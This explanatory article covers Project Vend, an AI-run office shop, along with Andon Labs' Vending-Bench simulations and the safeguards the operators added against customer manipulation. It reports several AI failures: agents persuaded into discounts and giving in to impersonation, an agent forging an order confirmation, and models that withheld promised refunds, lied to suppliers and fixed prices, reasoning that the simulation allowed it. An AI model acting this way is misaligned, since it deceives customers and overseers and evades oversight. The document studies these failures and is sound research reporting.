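# Project Vend's countermeasures against customer exploitation

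## The shop, its early losses and the changes its operators made

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI agent runs a small shop inside the offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic opened the shop in San Francisco in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by repeatedly using software tools, for example to search the web, send messages or change prices, and acting on the results. The staff named this one Claudius. In the first trial, phase one, it ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, soon found that they could talk it into discounts, free goods and sales below cost. The operators then changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the chain of command. By December 2025 they reported that weeks with a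 negative profit margin had largely disappeared, although customers were still getting things from Claudius that a shopkeeper should not give them.

### From simulation to lunchroom

The shop grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation that tested whether a language model could keep a very simple business going for months. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score was final net worth, which counted cash in hand, cash in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, though its worst run finished at $476, less than it started with.

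Vending-Bench simulated its buyers with a formula. Once a day, the software calculated sales by comparing each price with a reference price, applying the item's price elasticity (how strongly demand reacts to price), and adjusting for weekday, season and weather. Charging too much reduced sales, but buyers could not write to the model, plead with it or lie to it, so a model could do well without ever refusing anyone anything. Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, which covers a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, lists customer refund demands and adversarial suppliers among the additions.

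In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson recalled building the first version of Claudius in about three days by using nearly the same code as the first simulation and replacing the simulated parts. They expected an agent that would curate snacks, noticing what sold and occasionally trying something new, and they hadn't designed it to take customers' orders. Employees placed orders anyway, and requests for odd specialty items became the main business. Petersson said they had hoped for an entrepreneur who might stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but Claudius simply did what each person asked.

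### How an order travelled

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's film about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, follows an order for Swedish candy. An employee messages Claudius on Slack, the office chat system. Claudius searches the web for the product, emails wholesalers and sets a price. Once the employee agrees, Claudius places the order and the wholesaler ships it. At Claudius's request, someone from Andon Labs then collects the candy and loads it into the machine. Claudius tells the employee that it is ready, and the employee picks it up and pays.

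Parts of the shop's operation were staged. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Customers paid real money, but only when they collected their items. By then the shop had already bought the items, and customers could argue over the price until they collected them.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers, but its system prompt gave it little guidance on pricing or dealing with customers. In the excerpt that Anthropic published, the operators told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They also warned it, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0." The remaining lines covered its starting balance, its name and addresses, the machine's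 capacity, the hourly fee that Andon Labs charged for physical work, and a request to be concise. The excerpt contains no rule about discounts, no minimum price and nothing on when to give an item away or refuse a refund. The unpublished part of the prompt may have included such rules, but nothing in Claudius's conduct suggests that it did. The bankruptcy warning did little to limit generosity, because a shop with several hundred dollars can sell many items below cost before its balance reaches zero.

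Some customers wanted to buy something, while adversarial customers wanted to see the agent misbehave. Among Anthropic staff, the same person could easily be both. Anthropic wrote that employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Their dangerous requests mostly failed. Claudius refused a request for methamphetamine, turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, it politely declines a request for broadswords and flails. Claudius was therefore able to refuse customers, but it still agreed when one asked for 25% off.

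### What the shop lost

TIME reported that the shop went from $1,000 to just under $800 over about a month. The net-worth chart in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. One bad day could account for much of the fall. Lewis-Kraus describes an inadvertent fire sale of tungsten cubes that cut Claudius's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was worth between $800 and $1,000 that morning, the sale cost it roughly $140 to $170.

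A discount produces a loss whenever its percentage is larger than the item's original margin, which is price minus cost, divided by price. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00, giving a profit of $0.60 and a margin of 20%. With 25% off, the customer pays $2.25, the shop loses 15 cents, and the margin falls to about minus 7%. Claudius therefore needed an item's cost to determine whether a discount was safe.

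Claudius often didn't know what an item would cost when it quoted a price. The main example is the metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and the joke spread through the office. Claudius quoted prices for what it called "specialty metal items" without doing any research, and so offered potentially high-margin goods for less than it would have to pay for them. TIME put the resulting order at around 40 cubes, most of which Claudius sold at a loss. A customer who accepted one of these quotes in good faith lost the shop as much money as one who was trying to exploit it.

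The other losses came from giving in. Any discount, free item, refund, store credit or below-cost price that the shop grants because a customer asks for it is a concession, and Claudius made them in several forms:

- It handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them on Slack. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that appeals to fairness often did it: a colleague had a code, so it was unfair not to have one too.
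- It lowered prices that it had already quoted, when customers pointed to discounts that other people had received.
- It accepted codes that employees had simply made up. One of them got 100% off, by Lewis-Kraus's account.
- It gave items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

These concessions encouraged further ones. In Anthropic's film, an employee recalls persuading Claudius that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and needed a discount code for his followers. Claudius issued one for 10% off. When someone bought an expensive item and mentioned the code, Claudius rewarded the supposed influencer with a free tungsten cube. Other employees then began claiming to be influencers too, which did more damage than the 10% discount itself.

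The standing 25% discount for Anthropic employees shows the weakness most plainly, because here nobody was pressing for a better deal. An employee asked whether the discount made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point and agreed that its customer base was heavily concentrated. After further discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius could follow the argument and draw the right conclusion, yet it didn't apply that conclusion to later requests. Anthropic listed learning and memory among the substantial problems of this first trial, but the published account doesn't settle whether Claudius forgot its decision or remembered it and gave in anyway.

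### Not knowing and giving in

Seeing an item's cost would probably have stopped Claudius from quoting too low a price for a cube out of ignorance. It might well not have stopped Claudius from giving a cube away to a persistent colleague, because the price no longer depended on the cost at all. These two kinds of loss therefore need to be considered separately when judging what the operators did next. A record of what each item cost can prevent the ignorant quote, but it does nothing directly about an agent that knows the cost and yields anyway. A firm instruction against discounts is aimed at that yielding, but Claudius could follow it exactly and still sell at a list price that was too low from the start.

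Some cases had more than one cause. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, described one in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. A member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had earlier committed to a discount. That is about as much as the shop lost in its entire first month, although Graham did not say when this happened. The employee applied pressure, but the trick also worked because Claudius couldn't, or at least didn't, look up what it had promised.

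Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of the early losses by cause. It linked the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then tried to sell for less than it had paid, which suggests that ignorance of costs was the more expensive failing. But this inference rests on one episode, and people also talked Claudius into giving cubes away. Other failures belong to neither group. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had invented. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15.

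### What the operators changed

In its June report, Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and software around a model. It proposed stronger prompts, better search and software for keeping track of customers. Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes the reworked shop. Anthropic does not date most of the changes, so the list below largely follows the report's order, with one addition from the Latent Space interview.

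1. **Models.** Claude Sonnet 4.0 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced that.
2. **Instructions.** The operators rewrote Claudius's prompt in the light of phase one. Among other things they told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.
3. **Records.** Claudius received customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps track of customers, suppliers and orders, and an inventory system that always shows what it paid for each item.
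4. **Research and payment tools.** It could now use a web browser to compare suppliers, and payment links let it collect money before placing an order. Forms for feedback and a tool for setting reminders came with these.
5. **Parallel work.** Andon Labs split Claudius into several branches that shared some memory, so that one agent no longer had to jump between ten Slack conversations at once.
6. **A supervisor.** A second agent, Seymour Cash, became CEO, with the job of setting targets and approving financial decisions.
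7. **A merchandise agent.** Clothius took over the design and ordering of custom goods such as T-shirts and hats.
8. **More shops.** Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London.

The cost records and price checks mainly addressed Claudius's ignorance. The CEO and the new instructions on discounts were meant to stop Claudius from giving in to customers, and payment links kept customers from ordering first and arguing about the bill later. The newer models could in principle help with all of these problems.

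The operators did not train a model to be a shopkeeper, although Anthropic had suggested in June that rewarding sound business decisions during training might work in the longer term. They also did not add any sophisticated new guardrails or classifiers against jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model break its own rules. A classifier in this setting is a separate program that screens messages for such attempts. In phase two, Claudius therefore had better information, stricter orders and a boss, but no new filter on customers' messages.

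Anthropic notes that the line between the phases is not completely clean, because it kept changing the setup throughout and Andon Labs had already begun improving the tools when the June report came out. "Phase two" covers a series of setups that ran on at least two models, with a changing set of tools and agents. A figure reported for the whole period therefore cannot be attributed to any single item on the list without further evidence.

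## Newer models and firmer instructions

The three models that ran the shop in 2025, Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5, all belong to the middle-sized line of Claude models. In the 2026 Latent Space interview, Backlund said the agents were by then using the "latest Sonnet", without giving its number. The newest Sonnet either founder named was 4.6. Petersson called the first model Sonnet 3.5, but he was speaking from memory about a year later, and Anthropic named Sonnet 3.7 in its report on the first trial.

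Nobody had trained these models to run a shop, so a newer one could reduce concessions only if its general improvements also made it firmer with customers. The operators had a reason to doubt that they would.

### Trained to be helpful

Developers train chat models to satisfy the person typing, who in most uses is the person the model should serve. In Claudius's shop, that person is a customer who wants a lower price, while the owner, who wants a higher one, is present only as a few lines in the system prompt. Petersson told Latent Space that, as a result, when people asked for something free, the helpful assistant's answer was to say yes. Anthropic offered much the same explanation in December 2025, writing that it suspected the models made business decisions from something like the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

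On this account, customers don't have to trick the model to get a discount, because it treats "can I have this for free?" as a task, like a request to summarise a document. That would explain why Claudius refused requests for methamphetamine but still handed out discount codes. Its training had taught it that some requests are harmful, and a request for 25% off a bag of chips doesn't seem harmful.

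The best support comes from Andon Labs' other shops. By August 2025 the firm had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, had used six language models, and had served more than 500 people. Its *Safety Report August 2025* called all of the firm's agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they went to great lengths to please whoever was talking to them. Common mistakes included giving discounts against explicit instructions and quoting over-optimistic prices. None of the agents made a meaningful profit. Some ran on OpenAI's models, so the weakness can't have been a quirk of one version of Claude.

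One exchange from those machines shows the deference clearly. An agent running on Sonnet 4.0 had declared a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1, and offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. A customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent thought he meant $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to do the math correctly. It replied that he was absolutely right, recorded $50,000 of credit, and let him pay the $1,000 bill from that credit, which left him with about $49,000 of credit for free. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss, though the loss would have become real only when he spent the credit.

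The agent first interpreted the request harmlessly but abandoned that interpretation as soon as the customer objected, as one would expect from the helpfulness diagnosis. But the same Happy Hour also included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and Andon Labs took the episode as evidence of both poor general reasoning and misplaced priorities. An agent that doesn't recognize that $1 is far too little for a truck would lose money even if it weren't trying to please customers.

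Practically every deception that Andon Labs had found by then involved an agent making something up to please a customer. In these shops, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept to this claim when Backlund challenged it. Another, running on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team when Petersson asked who made sure that prices were fair, and then gave four names.

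The idea that Claudius gave things away because it was trying to be helpful is plausible, and the pattern across several models supports it, but neither operator has tested it separately. A test would require running the same shop, with the same prompt and similar customers, on two versions of a model that differed only in how strongly their training had rewarded helpfulness. Petersson's impression is that newer models act less like assistants, which he connects with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results. This fits the idea, but newer models also reason better and cope better with long tasks, and either of those could make them better at running a shop.

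### Telling Claudius not to

Anthropic wrote that better prompts helped with Claudius's tendency to give unwise discounts, and that more aggressive prompting eventually curbed some of the CEO agent's bad habits. It did not publish the wording of these prompts, the dates it introduced them, or the number of discounts Claudius gave before and after. The counts of concessions in the December report compare the periods before and after the CEO agent was introduced.

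Anthropic added that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. This makes the effect of the prompts hard to judge. For example, if staff ask for 40 discounts a week and Claudius agrees to half, it gives 20. If they then ask for only 20, it gives 10, even though it still agrees half the time. Showing that Claudius had become firmer would require counting requests as well as discounts.

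Andon Labs also saw agents break explicit instructions against discounting, which is direct evidence that a written rule is not enough. Reminders during the conversation worked better. Staff or a well-meaning customer could offset the flow of exploitative requests by reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible. The Happy Hour, for example, ended after somebody asked whether the offer was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, putting the cost of the goods at about $493,345 against $40 of revenue, and then cancelled orders it had accepted at $1.

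Like begging, a reminder may work because the agent tends to go along with whoever has just made a point. In phase one, Claudius readily agreed when an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, but it was offering discounts again within days. If this is right, a reminder helps only until the next persuasive customer arrives, and somebody has to keep repeating it. People in an office won't do that reliably, so it made some sense to give the job to a second agent.

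By 2026, Backlund thought Claudius had generally become better at avoiding quotes that were too low and therefore had less need for a CEO to watch it. This was his impression as an operator, and he gave Latent Space no figures and did not say which months he was comparing. His impression also does not show that Claudius gives in to customers less often, because by then it had cost records and instructions to check prices, which alone could have prevented many low quotes.

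### Unpaid refunds and price-fixing in simulation

While Claudius was apparently getting better at pricing, Andon Labs was finding a different fault in newer models. The evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, the year-long simulation, and Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several models run rival machines at the same location. The models in the Arena buy from the same suppliers, can see each other's stock, and can email, trade with and pay one another. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news aggregator. Claude World, a site for users of Anthropic's coding tool, quotes the system prompt's instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the model's bank balance after one year.

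Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than the Sonnets, followed that instruction closely. In February 2026 it finished its simulated year with about $8,017, compared with about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. It did this partly by keeping money it had agreed to return. A simulated customer wanted $3.50 back for a faulty product, apparently the expired Snickers bar mentioned in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 4.6 considered whether to be honest with the customer and whether $3.50 was worth the time the emails would take. It then promised the refund by email and never paid it. Andon Labs could read the model's reasoning as well as its emails, so it could tell that the model had considered not paying and hadn't simply forgotten.

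Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers about buying exclusively from them, and in the Arena it agreed with its rivals to sell water at $3. Andon Labs had routinely asked an AI coding tool to search the records of its runs for anything interesting, and with earlier models the search had usually found nothing. For Opus 4.6, Petersson recalled, it returned about ten lies and around a hundred instances of price-fixing. He was speaking loosely, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that the behaviour was frequent.

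Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, did similar things. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, has a separate section on Andon Labs' findings. The founders told Latent Space that the section described Mythos as clearly more aggressive than earlier models. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies and dictated the competitor's prices.

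The next release, Opus 4.8, broke the trend. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found no cases of the model lying about refunds or using supplies as leverage. It still fixed prices knowingly, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas Sonnet 4.5, which had run the real shop in phase two, gave ethical reasons for declining.

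Claude Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement within two weeks. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations the firm runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

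Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic had just presented it as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. It set a record on Vending-Bench 2, with an average final balance of $11,181.87 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon Labs saw the model make up supplier bids, break agreements with rival agents and ignore customer complaints that should have led to refunds in the tests.

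The founders had told Latent Space that OpenAI's and Google's recent models almost never behaved like this. That claim has since become harder to defend, at least for OpenAI. Its GPT-5.6 Sol won the July Arena round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all the agents were paying $1.50 for a drink, and Sol proposed that none of them sell it for less than $2.15, a margin of about 30%. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

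### Whether firmness comes at the customer's expense

In phase one, Claudius gave customers discounts and free items that it should have refused. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund that it owed, then kept the money. It gave up less to customers than Claudius did and ended with a higher balance. Anyone who judges a shopkeeping agent only by its profits, or by how few concessions it makes, would therefore count withholding an owed refund as an improvement.

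The two Opus releases of spring 2026 make it look as if a model must be either hard on everyone or soft on everyone. Opus 4.7 lied about refunds and bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 stopped lying to customers but sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". In its system card, Anthropic called Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), but said its safeguards close the gap in practice. The link collection Backlist reproduces a post on X whose writer thought the card explained the poor result on Vending-Bench.

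But eagerness to please customers does not explain everything Opus 4.8 did. It charged much more for Coke than its competitors and kept the price there even when sales stopped. It also did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. The firm hypothesizes that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, which forced it to condense its records more often and so forget more. Forgetting may therefore explain some of its gullibility.

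The other models fit the pattern even less well. Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every level of reasoning effort and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices in those five Arena runs and still beat the model that kept proposing it. These results suggest that dishonesty doesn't guarantee good performance and that a model can do well without joining a cartel. The trade-off between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is real, but it may be specific to how Anthropic trained those two models.

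None of these results measures the skill that Claudius lacked. A scam supplier tests whether a model can spot a bad deal, and a refund claim tests whether it pays what it owes, but neither shows whether it would give a discount code to a colleague who has chatted amiably with it for half an hour. A good shopkeeper would refuse the code and honour the refund, and a model could in principle do both.

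### Why the shop may differ

The instructions in the simulation are harsher than those in the shop. A model told to do whatever it takes may behave worse than one told to generate profits by stocking popular products. Andon Labs tested how much the wording matters by changing the prompt for several models. When told that only ethical conduct counted towards the score, the models stopped misbehaving. Milder wordings had intermediate effects, with the models becoming less aggressive as the instructions did. This matters for the shop because the operators responded to the shopkeeper's generosity with firmer prompts, and they prompted the CEO agent in particular to put profit first. Taking that approach too far might lead the shopkeeper to cheat.

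The models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". When Andon Labs told a model outright that its actions affected nobody, it behaved even worse. Models might therefore treat customers better if they recognise that the customers are real, but Backlund said it isn't obvious that they would recognise this.

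The founders disagree about whether the office or the simulation is closer to ordinary business. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, Petersson argued that an office full of AI researchers is probably less realistic than the simulation, because the researchers treat the agent as a mascot to play with. Backlund replied that people will try to mess with any agent they can chat with. If he is right, a shop open to the public would need a model that can withstand manipulation by Anthropic's staff and will also pay a stranger $3.50.

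Anthropic's December report contains no case of Claudius promising a refund and keeping the money. During the period it covers, the shop ran on Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5, which came before the models that worried Andon Labs. The "latest Sonnet" of 2026 may behave differently. Petersson included Sonnet 4.6 among the models in which Andon Labs had repeatedly seen lying and price-fixing.

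## Price checks, cost records and customer tools

In phase two, the operators introduced a price check. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to find out what it cost and how soon it could arrive before answering. This was easier than following a rule against discounts, which requires a model to disappoint the person it is talking to. Anthropic counted the price check among the most effective changes it made.

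### One request, before and after

When an employee asked for an item such as a metal cube in phase one, Claudius could have researched the request with the web search tool it already had. But it often replied immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The real cost showed up in the shop's balance only after the employee had accepted the offer and the shop had bought the item.

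Anthropic reported in June 2025 that one customer, an employee, suggested Claudius take pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. This made these blind quotes riskier, because the shop can raise the price of an underpriced snack the next week but has only one chance to price a one-off order correctly.

In phase two, the operators prompted Claudius to double-check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. A new browser let Claudius read prices and delivery details on suppliers' websites. Customers tended to get higher prices and longer waits than before, but the quotes were more realistic.

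Anthropic credits both the instruction and the tools but does not report how much each contributed. In phase one, a search tool alone was not enough.

Anthropic compared the change to bureaucracy, arguing that checklists give an organisation a kind of memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. This suits Claudius, which decided to end discount codes but didn't stick to that decision. A step written into the prompt is there in every conversation, so it doesn't depend on Claudius's memory of its last bad quote.

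The procedure may also have worked because it didn't conflict with the model's training to be helpful. Unlike refusing a discount, looking up a price is part of helping someone buy a cube. Neither operator has tested this explanation, but it would account for why a price check succeeded where instructions against discounts often failed.

Anthropic published no figures on how often Claudius followed the procedure or how far its quotes rose.

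### What the check does to a discount

Researching costs before quoting a price can prevent losses even if Claudius remains easy to persuade. In an invented example, a cube costs $100 from the supplier plus $15 for shipping, or $115 in all. If Claudius quotes $80 without checking, the shop loses $35 even without a discount. If it researches the cost and aims for a 50% margin, the minimum that the CEO agent ordered, it divides $115 by 0.5 and quotes $230. If a customer then talks it into a 25% discount, the price falls to $172.50 and the shop still makes $57.50.

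| Sale of the invented cube | Price | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted without research | $80.00 | −$35.00 | −44% |
| Researched, full price | $230.00 | $115.00 | 50% |
| Researched, 25% off | $172.50 | $57.50 | 33% |
| Researched, 50% off | $115.00 | $0.00 | 0% |
| Researched, 60% off | $92.00 | −$23.00 | −25% |

The shop breaks even at 50% off, because the largest discount it can give without a loss equals the original margin. If an item costs C and sells for P, a discount d lowers the price to P × (1 − d), which covers the cost as long as d is at most the margin, (P − C) / P. Claudius would have to charge at least $153.33 for this cube to avoid a loss after the standing 25% staff discount.

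The price check could therefore save the shop money without making Claudius any better at refusing discounts. The same customer could still negotiate 25% off, and the shop would make a profit.

Repeated concessions use up this protection, and a price check does not prevent a second or third reduction. Two successive cuts of 25% lower the hypothetical cube's price to $129.38, leaving a profit of $14.38. A third lowers it to $97.03, a loss of $17.97. Giving the cube away costs the full $115, which the shop can recover with one full-price sale at a 50% margin or four at a 20% margin.

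Researching costs also doesn't reveal what customers are willing to pay, so an item priced for a generous margin may still not sell. In phase one, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, for Sumo Citrus, from $2.50 to $2.95.

### Records of costs and promises

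The price check covers products the shop has not yet bought. For goods already in stock, the inventory system shows what the shop paid. This also guards against quoting prices without knowing the cost, but not against giving in to customers.

The cost figure is useful only if it is complete, and Anthropic does not say whether it includes shipping. If the system left out shipping and showed only $100 for the invented cube, a sale at $110 would look profitable but lose $5.

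Someone also has to keep the stock records accurate. In November 2025, Anthropic lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal newsroom to test both the old and reworked setups. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the Hebrew version of a Journal reporter's account, describes a cabinet and a refrigerator with no sensors or door locks. The reporter filled them and logged the contents by hand. Claudius could track touchscreen sales, but if someone took a can without paying, it would have kept counting that can as stock.

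One colleague got $200 by claiming that Claudius had once promised a discount. With the CRM system, Claudius could have searched for the promise and, finding no record of it, had a reason to refuse. In phase one it had only its own notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

But records protect an agent only if it consults them. Andon Labs found that its agents sometimes gave customers false information because they forgot to check it with an available tool. The agents also told customers that orders were on the way before contacting a supplier. In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund recalled asking an agent for the confirmation of one such order. The agent wrote itself an email that looked like a confirmation and forwarded it to the operators.

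An agent that does this could also put false entries into a CRM. A customer could exploit the same weakness by persuading Claudius to log a discount and later pointing to the entry as proof. A CRM also can't verify claims about the outside world, such as whether an employee has followers who need a discount code.

Andon Labs had already given its office agents a memory of each person they chatted with, but Petersson said this was meant to make them more fun to talk to. A record of a customer's repeated discount requests is useful to a firm shopkeeper, but a shopkeeper eager to please regulars might treat it as a reason to grant another discount.

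### Payment before ordering

Payment links strengthen the bargaining position of even a shopkeeper that reasons well, because the customer pays before the shop buys anything. Suppose the shop has already spent $115 on a cube engraved with a customer's initials, and the customer now offers $60. Nobody else wants the cube, so the shop should accept, since it loses $55 that way and $115 if it refuses. If Claudius had asked for payment before ordering the cube, it could have turned down the $60 and lost nothing.

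The links may also have prevented a repeat of an error from phase one, when Claudius sent customers to a Venmo account it had invented. A link created by a payment tool should lead to a real account, although Anthropic did not give this as a reason for adding the tool.

A payment link doesn't prevent the agent from charging too little. If Claudius sends a link for $80, the shop still loses $35. A link also doesn't help when the agent accepts something other than money. In Andon Labs' Happy Hour case, the customer covered his $1,000 bill with store credit from the same purchase.

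Claudius could also set itself reminders. Anthropic listed this among its "quality of life" tools and did not claim that it reduced losses. Reminders could help Claudius chase a late delivery or an unpaid order, and so avoid some refunds, but they won't correct a quote that is too low. Claudius also has to decide what to be reminded of, so reminders are less useful against a weakness it doesn't recognise. Andon Labs separately sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. The message was meant to help the firm monitor them, and the firm reported no effect on discounts.

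The operators had some reason to choose these tools themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that when Andon Labs let models build their own tools for a similar business, the models produced complicated inventory systems with unnecessary features. They tended to design everything at once, when it would have been better to start with something simple and improve it.

### Who approves a purchase

In phase two, Claudius could browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay on them, so that a person would always check a purchase first. Even if a customer persuaded Claudius to order something, Claudius could not complete the purchase by itself.

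The agent at one of Andon Labs' machines could see only the names of Slack users. Some people impersonated an Andon Labs employee by creating an identical profile, and they convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The shop lost nothing, because a human still had to complete the purchase and nobody placed the order. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license language-processing algorithms from MIT for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

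Backlund said in 2025 that Andon Labs stepped in on large purchases but was otherwise very lenient in approving purchases. For example, he said it would refuse a request for a titanium cube costing about $6,000 from an agent that somebody had thoroughly manipulated.

A check on purchases also misses most concessions. A person asked to approve the invented cube sees an ordinary $115 order and may never see the $80 quote that causes the loss. The approver also would not see a discount on snacks already in the fridge, a free bag of chips or store credit. Refunds were a partial exception in one of Andon Labs' deployments, where its staff handled them manually, but the firm did not say whether they ever refused one.

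Andon Labs' software also blocked any purchase that exceeded the balance of the agent's bank account, which was an entry in the firm's database. Petersson recalled an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with only about $1,600 available. When it got an error, it bought three and had about $100 left.

In the Journal test, Claudius at first needed a human to approve its orders but later could make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000, according to Globes. Futurism's *King Claudius* also describes a move from human approval to greater freedom. A cap on single purchases does little to limit total spending, since twelve purchases of $80 would use $960. Claudius also obtained a PlayStation 5, which costs far more than $80. Globes does not explain whether a person approved that order or the cap failed to stop it.

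By 2026, the agents in Anthropic's shop could buy from Amazon themselves through computer use, operating the website by clicking and typing. Petersson had said in 2025 that this was possible but slow. Backlund said that Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because the CEO would handle it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and hadn't read the message, so it completed the order and cheerfully reported this directly beneath Seymour's instruction.

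The mix-up shows how little protection a chat message offers once an agent can pay, even though no manipulative customer was involved. A purchasing tool that required Seymour's approval would have stopped the order whether or not Claudius had read the message. Backlund had earlier said that when the agents gained more autonomy, Andon Labs would probably set a spending limit and see what happened, but he did not mention a limit when he told this story.

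### Separate conversations and a merchandise agent

Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches. Each branch handles its own conversation and has mostly that conversation in its context. The branches share some memory, so customers still feel that they are dealing with one Claudius.

Backlund described the change as an improvement in customer service. It could also stop mistakes from spreading between conversations. In the spring of 2025, Claudius came to believe during an argument with Backlund that it was human. It carried this belief into conversations with customers and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Separate branches should make this kind of spread less likely, and should also make it harder for one customer's price to end up in another's order.

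Giving each customer a separate branch of Claude, with a memory shared between branches, does not make a branch harder to persuade. Backlund said that Claude usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages but always came to believe a story built up over ten or more. A branch devoted to one customer still reads all ten messages, with fewer other messages to distract it. A false promise stored in the shared memory could also reach every branch.

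The operators gave custom merchandise, which had become one of the most common kinds of request, to a separate agent called Clothius. It had special tools for placing an image on a product and ordering the result. Anthropic considered Clothius a more successful addition than the CEO agent, partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drinks.

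Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports margins above 40% on personalised T-shirts and stress balls. At a 40% margin, the shop could give 25% off and still keep a 20% margin. An Anthropic-branded stress ball was the most popular custom product. However, a dedicated agent and better records did not prevent every low price. Hats with the name of the business, Vendings and Stuff, sold very cheaply, and Anthropic wasn't entirely sure why.

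Custom goods may also be easier to price profitably, because customers can't compare the price of an office's own stress ball with a supermarket's, as they can with a can of cola. This could have raised the shop's margins even if neither agent had become better at refusing customers' requests, so the change in products is a rival explanation for the improved profits.

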